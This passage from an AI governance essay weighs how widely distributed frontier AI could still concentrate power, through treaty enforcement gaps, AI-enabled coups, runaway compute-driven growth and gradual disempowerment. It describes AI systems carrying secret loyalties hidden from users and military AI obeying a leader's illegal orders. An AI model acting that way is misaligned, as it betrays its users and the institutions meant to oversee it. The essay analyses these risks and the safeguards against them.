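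The treaty can also limit what enforcers learn and whom they can target. With the sealed tests that Baker and colleagues propose, an inspector would learn only whether a model had passed or failed. Buterin's all-or-nothing approvals prevent the bodies that issue them from singling out one country, but this also makes the approvals useless against a single cheat.

Exemptions are another way to concentrate power. If punishment required a vote of the UN Security Council, each of its five permanent members could veto action against itself or an ally. The rules would then be enforced against Belmark but not against the United States or China. CFR's wording might still apply as long as both countries obeyed the rules, but they could stop at any time.

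### Could one actor seize power or pull ahead?

Overthrowing a government has always required other people's cooperation. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must keep working and enough of the public must stay at home, so a coup can fail if too many refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people a plotter needs. They identify three conditions that would make such a coup more likely, and wide distribution affects each of them differently.

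| Condition | What wide distribution changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers and weapons obey one leader instead of the law | Very little | Any government can give its own forces such systems |
| AI systems have secret loyalties that users can't detect | Customers can compare systems from different builders | Models built on the same base may share the hidden loyalty |
| A small group has exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design | Other countries have similar systems | One agency or company may still have the only such system within its country |

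If fifty builders of advanced AI were spread across fifty countries, each could have a monopoly in its own country. In a hypothetical country called Belmark, the only frontier laboratory supplies software for the army's drones, the police and the tax office. The president orders the laboratory's director to make every system follow presidential commands, including illegal ones. Carrying out this order might take a dozen engineers, whereas a conventional coup would need thousands of soldiers. The forty-nine laboratories abroad would not directly help Belmark's parliament, but they would make it much harder for the president to conquer other countries.

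Common rules could address this if they covered military and government systems. They could require military AI to refuse unlawful orders, require independent teams to search for secret loyalties, and give parliaments and courts access to systems as capable as the executive's. Davidson and colleagues favour measures like these. But a treaty on dangerous models could omit them all, and the armed forces are where governments are least willing to admit foreign inspectors.

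An actor could also gain control without a coup by growing faster than everyone else. In *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (2025), Davidson considers whether a country with a lead in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anybody. A larger economy keeps the same relative lead over a smaller one if both grow at the same percentage rate, but its lead widens if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. This could happen once AI systems and robots do most of the work, because more output would pay for more of them, including AI researchers that improve the rest.

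Suppose each economy's yearly growth rate is 10 percent times its size. A follower of size 1 initially grows at 10 percent a year, and a leader of size 2 at 20 percent. An economy that starts at size y₀ reaches size y₀ / (1 − 0.1 × y₀ × t) after t years.

| Years | Leader's size | Follower's size | Leader's size as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
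| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

After five years the formula makes the leader infinitely large, which cannot happen. Real growth would slow when the country ran short of energy, land or minerals, perhaps well before it had outgrown the others. Growth also depends on trade, so other countries could slow a leader that imports its chips from Taiwan and the machines to make them from the Netherlands, at least until it can make everything at home.

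How much wide distribution helps depends on why growth speeds up. If the cause is better ideas, builders close to the frontier soon learn or rediscover them, and everyone's growth rises together. But if the cause is more chips and robots, equally good models are little help to a country with a hundredth of the leader's computing power. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by a few months, and that delay would matter far more if the leading economy doubled in size every year.

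Brandt and Segal report that 68 percent of respondents expected AI's productivity gains to go mostly to advanced economies or a small number of private actors. These respondents were predicting inequality, which is much more likely than one country outgrowing all the others combined.

### Could people lose influence with no one seizing it?

Almost everyone could also lose power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need human participation. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture has always needed people to make it and pass it on. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, even if no AI system rebels and no dictator takes power.

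Suppose taxes on wages provide 70 percent of the Belmark government's revenue, so a general strike would soon force it to negotiate. Twenty years later, AI does nine-tenths of the work, and taxes on AI companies have replaced nine-tenths of that revenue. A general strike now threatens only 7 percent of revenue. People can still vote, but the government depends much more on a few companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries whose governments rely on oil money and so have less need to please their citizens.

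Losses in one area can also make losses in another harder to resist. Companies that earn most of a country's income can pay for lobbying and AI-written news, which may help them win laws that let them automate more. Power could also end up concentrated in AI systems themselves, according to *Keep the Future Human*.

Critics answer that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would warn people about such losses and help prevent them. People could also own shares in AI companies and live on the profits. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent because they do little paid work but have considerable political influence in many democracies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give voters and courts time to react.

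These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but they are less convincing as reasons to ignore it. Pensioners' votes count because institutions respect elections, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions might stop respecting them once they no longer needed voters. An AI adviser could warn people that they were losing influence, but each person might still choose the cheaper automated service. The evidence on both sides is thin, because no society has yet automated most of its work.

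Competition among fifty builders could make this problem worse, as it does in Critch's story of automated companies. Common rules could help too, for example by requiring human judges in every major country or taxing automated companies to pay citizens an income. *Keep the Future Human* also suggests tracking whose data contributed to a model and paying those people. This would spread income but wouldn't make anyone harder to replace.

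### How wide distribution does protect people

Rival suppliers are the most obvious benefit. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found signs of competition in one marketplace, where the use of open and closed models fluctuated with their relative price and capabilities. A customer who can switch to another model is harder to overcharge or threaten. When the United States cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a company with a comparable open-weight model on its own machines could have kept working. A second American supplier would have protected the company less reliably, because the same government could have cut off access to that supplier too.

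*Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that if AI systems do what their owners want, regulators can use open models to watch companies, and consumers can use them to defend their own interests. A company or government with the only such system would be much harder to oversee. This seems right about access, but how well it holds depends on computing power. A regulator with the same model as a company but a hundredth of its chips could check only a sample of the company's decisions, as tax inspectors do with tax returns.

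The option to leave also restrains those in power. If Belmark's president abused the national laboratory, its researchers could take jobs abroad and its customers could buy from other countries. The people of Belmark could also see that life was better elsewhere, and Caplan considers this a weakness of totalitarian governments. Common rules weaken this protection in the areas they cover, because nobody can escape a bad rule that applies everywhere. This is another reason to keep common rules narrow. A ban on releasing models that help people make pathogens takes away much less freedom than requiring a licence to publish software anywhere in the world.

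Courts, parliaments, newspapers and rival parties protect people inside each country. They could probably do more than forty-nine foreign laboratories to prevent a coup in Belmark. AI may strengthen them, for example by helping a small newspaper read a million pages of government contracts. But they work only where they already have some independence, and many of the countries that could build frontier AI by 2035 may not be democracies.

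### Applying the test to Inclusive Governance

CFR's definition answers parts of the test and leaves a great deal open.

| Question | What the definition settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the compute? | Dozens of actors can develop frontier AI independently | How unequal their computing power is, and how many rent it from the same companies |
| Who writes the rules? | All major countries follow the same ones | Who drafts and amends them, and whether small builders can afford to comply |
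| Who enforces them? | Enforcement mechanisms exist | Who runs them, who can overrule them, and whether they work against great powers |
| Could one actor seize power or pull ahead? | No single builder has the only frontier AI | Coups within a country, secret loyalties, and growth based on having more chips |
| Could people lose influence gradually? | Nothing | Whether institutions still need people or have to listen to them |

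The compute question is the easiest to quantify. If no company or state has more than 20 percent of the computing power used to run AI, the effective number cannot fall below five. An assessor should calculate it separately for owners, users and countries, because many users may rent from only three owners. The other questions need judgement, but most of the evidence is observable, such as who can appoint inspectors, how long emergency powers last and whether the treaty covers armies.

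Two worlds could then be at the same corner of CFR's grid and still differ greatly in how concentrated control is. In one, fifty laboratories each own enough chips to train their models but rent nearly all the computing power they need to run them from three American companies. The largest developers drafted the safety tests, a single agency can stop any training run, and several presidents command armies of AI systems that obey them personally. In the other, no country has more than a fifth of the computing power, small developers helped write the rules, two separate bodies must agree to a long shutdown, and military AI refuses unlawful orders. Control would be far less concentrated in the second world, but its people could still slowly lose their influence if they automated most of their work and set up no other way to be heard.
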